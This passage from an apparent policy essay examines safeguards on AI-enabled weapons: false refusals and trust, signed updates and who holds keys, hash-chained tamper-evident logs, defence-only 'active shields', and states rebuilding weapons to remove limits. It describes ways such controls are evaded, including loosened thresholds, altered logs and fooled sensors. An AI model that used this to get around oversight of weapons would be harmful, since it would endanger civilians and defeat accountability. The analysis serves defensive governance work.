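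A safeguard can make the people around it less careful. Galliott and Scholz (2020), in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, list complacency and a transfer of responsibility among the possible consequences of their design. A targeting officer who expects the missile to catch mistakes may spend less time looking for them.

### False refusals and the value of accuracy

In January 1987, three freight locomotives in Maryland ran past a stop signal into the path of a passenger train, and 16 people died. Investigators found that someone had muted the cab's warning whistle with tape. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley call the habit of ignoring or switching off automatic systems "disuse" and identify frequent false alarms as a common cause.

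In experiments, false alarms make people less willing to respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had volunteers work on a task while alarms of varying reliability went off. About 90 per cent roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine, so they responded to about half the alarms when half were genuine.

False refusals can outnumber correct ones even when a weapon's software is fairly accurate, because protected targets may be rare. For example, soldiers might propose 1,000 shots, ten of them at protected people or places. If the software blocks nine of these ten, but also 5 per cent of the 990 lawful shots (about 50), only nine of its 59 refusals are correct. If soldiers with an override behaved like the volunteers, they would respect about 15 per cent of refusals without knowing which were correct, so only one or two of the nine correct refusals would stop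 a shot.

Now suppose engineers reduce the false refusals to 0.1 per cent of lawful shots, or about one. The software still catches nine protected targets, so nine of its ten refusals are now correct. Soldiers who followed the same habit would respect about eight of those nine. The software would therefore prevent several times as many bad shots as before, because soldiers would trust it more.

Soldiers under fire may behave differently from volunteers in a laboratory, and they have more to lose when a weapon wrongly refuses to fire. Uber's engineers also weakened a safeguard because of false alarms. Greater accuracy therefore gives people less reason to remove a constraint, as well as better protecting those it covers, and spending on better sensors may do more good than adding another lock.

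Engineers must reduce false refusals by making the software better at telling targets apart. Making it less sensitive would also reduce them, but it would let more unlawful shots through. Greater accuracy cannot help when people dislike a constraint because it works. The Israeli officer who complained about the stricter limit on civilian deaths was objecting to refusals that the limit was meant to produce.

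### Keys held outside the unit and signed software

Requiring signed software can stop soldiers from loosening a constraint during a battle. Whoever approves an update uses a secret number, called a private key, to attach a digital signature to it. The weapon stores a matching public key, which can check the signature but cannot produce one. If anyone changes the update after approval, the check fails and the weapon keeps its old software. Phones reject altered updates in much the same way.

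The signature has to cover the settings as well as the code. Otherwise, a unit could lower the certainty threshold or shrink a no-fire zone without changing the program. A valid signature shows only who approved the software. If the approved version assigns too much certainty to its target identifications, the signature check will preserve that error.

The lock limits the influence of the operator's and commander's interests by giving the decision to someone outside the unit. Arkin's two-key override lacked this separation. The lock also causes delay. If new jamming disables a drone unit's radio, the unit may need an update that day, and the key holder may be asleep, out of contact or dead.

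Designers can reduce this drawback by requiring the outside key only for changes that loosen a constraint. The weapon would still fire at targets the existing rules allow, and any operator could tighten the rules immediately. A nuclear lock is more restrictive, because a missile can't be used without the code.

Several people can share control of a lock. Suppose the maker, the ministry and an independent inspector each have a key, and each has a 90 per cent chance, independently of the others, of answering within an hour. For a change they would all support, the rules compare as follows:

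| Signatures required | Chance of approval within an hour | Can the maker and ministry bypass the inspector? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | Yes |
| Any two | 97.2% | Yes |
| The inspector and one other | 89.1% | No |
| All three | 72.9% | No |

Requiring any two signatures does little to protect civilians if the maker wants a sale and the ministry wants looser constraints, because those two can sign without the inspector. Making the inspector's signature compulsory prevents this, but it lengthens the wait in about one case in ten.

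### Who should hold the key?

The maker knows the software best but depends on the customer for future orders. Armies also fear that a supplier could use such a key against them, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

A ministry can respond quickly, understands the military situation, and is less likely than the unit to act out of fear or anger. But it wants to win the same war. In Gaza, the order that loosened the limits came from above, so a key held by the ministry would have made no difference.

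An ally that supplies the weapons is more independent. American officers who warned that Israel's model was underestimating civilian numbers could not stop a strike, but they could have if they had held a key. However, the ally may support the war, or may withhold its signature to win an unrelated concession. Few governments would want their defence to depend on the outcome of another country's election.

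An inspector with no stake in the war has the least reason to loosen a constraint, but it would be hard to find a government that would accept one. US and Russian opposition has so far blocked even a mandate to negotiate a treaty on these weapons, and an international inspector with power over their software is much further away.

A national body that answers to the legislature seems more realistic. It could sign the permanent protections before a war, when there is time to test them, and leave temporary mission settings to military lawyers outside the unit. But it would still belong to the state that owns the weapon, so it could come under political pressure, as the Pentagon's test office did.

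### Logs that show tampering

A government that will not let outsiders approve changes might still let them find out about changes later. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), published by DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, argues that AI systems can record the information they considered and the options they rejected. Such a record "provides the evidence required to hold [commanders] to account". But this works only if the commanders cannot rewrite the record.

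One solution links the entries of a log together. The computer gives each entry a fingerprint, which is a short string of characters calculated from its contents and from the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is a public mathematical function that produces a different result if even one character of its input changes. If an officer alters entry 40 to hide a lowered threshold, the fingerprint of entry 40 changes, and so does every later one. The officer could recalculate them all, but the new fingerprints would not match the copies an outside body received before the change.

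The outside body needs only the fingerprints until it opens an investigation. They reveal nothing useful about the log's contents, which addresses much of the military's concern about secrecy. An investigator can later demand the full log and check it against the fingerprints. In Gaza, a log like this could have shown Lavender's threshold on each day of the war and how long officers spent on each name.

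Logging hardly slows the operator down, though soldiers may hesitate to use a lawful override if they expect lawyers to second-guess it. A weapon that explodes on its target destroys its own log unless it has already sent a copy, and jamming can block the transmission. If the software recorded a civilian as a fighter, the fingerprint would preserve that error. Keeping a log also doesn't guarantee an investigation, so the outside body needs the power to demand records and publish what it finds.

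### Weapons limited to defence

An "active shield" would be a weapon with built-in limits that prevent its use for attack. It would restrain a whole state, whereas locks and logs mostly restrain a unit or its commanders. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in 1987. It reappears in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Without such reassurance, rivals might be tempted to attack first.

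In the most ambitious version, the weapon would work only after its sensors had confirmed an enemy attack. Simpler versions would limit where it could go. A short-range interceptor has such a physical limit, because it lacks the fuel to reach another country's cities. Patell and Guest also imagine a long-range missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. They think such limits might be easier to agree on and harder to fool, because a machine can determine its location more easily than it can determine whether an attack has occurred.

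A shield that is easy to fool would be dangerous for both sides. Its owner might trick it into unlocking for a surprise attack, while an enemy might prevent it from detecting a real attack, leaving the defences locked. Patell and Guest add that each government would have a reason to push for criteria that it secretly knew how to evade.

Rivals would also need to verify that the limits remained in place and that the owner had no large stock of ordinary weapons. Fuel tanks and launchers are relatively easy to inspect. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory in each other's country for 13 years.

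Software is harder to check. Inspectors could pick weapons at random and compare each one's software fingerprint with that of the approved version. If the owner had altered one weapon in 20, a sample of 59 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered weapon. But the owner could change the software after the inspectors left, so they would need to seal the computers and visit repeatedly. They would also need to read the software with their own equipment, because a weapon's computer could be programmed to report the expected fingerprint.

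Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today. They point out that even imperfect shields could help if they made a surprise attack likely to fail while leaving the defence strong. The drawback is that commanders could not use these weapons to strike an enemy's bases or retake lost ground beyond the permitted area.

Active shields also protect states better than they protect civilians. Israel was attacked on 7 October 2023, so a weapon that unlocked after an attack would have been available for the whole war in Gaza. A limit on where the weapon could be used might have protected people there, but the Israeli government would have had to accept it before the war.

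### The owner can rebuild the weapon

A state that owns a weapon can usually open it, replace the computer and load software that accepts a different key. It can also order a new model without the constraint. Patell and Guest note that coded locks on nuclear weapons can stop an individual from launching them, but not the military as a whole. The same applies to a signed no-fire zone if the ministry controls the factory.

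Rebuilding still takes time, money and skilled people, some of whom may object or talk to a journalist. An officer who is short of targets can lower a threshold in a minute but cannot redesign a missile the same day. The designs are therefore most useful against decisions made under pressure and least useful against a government with months to prepare.

Patell and Guest consider ways to deter states from rebuilding their AI systems without constraints. For example, a state could agree that some of its existing systems would automatically lock or break down if anyone detected it building unconstrained ones. But a false alarm could disable systems belonging to a state that had kept its word, and states would have to accept the arrangement in the first place.

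Lack of willingness may be a bigger obstacle than lack of technology. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) told a Red Cross conference that weapons could be made to comply better with the laws of war, but that there was too little investment and interest in the necessary controls. She said militaries generally do not want their options "unreasonably limited".

A treaty can make rebuilding unlawful, though governments can leave treaties too. The Mine Ban Treaty, a separate agreement that bans all anti-personnel mines, lets countries withdraw only when they are not at war. Ukraine tried to suspend its obligations during the war with Russia, and the other members rejected the suspension. Their decision upheld the rule but gave them no control over the mines Ukraine already had.
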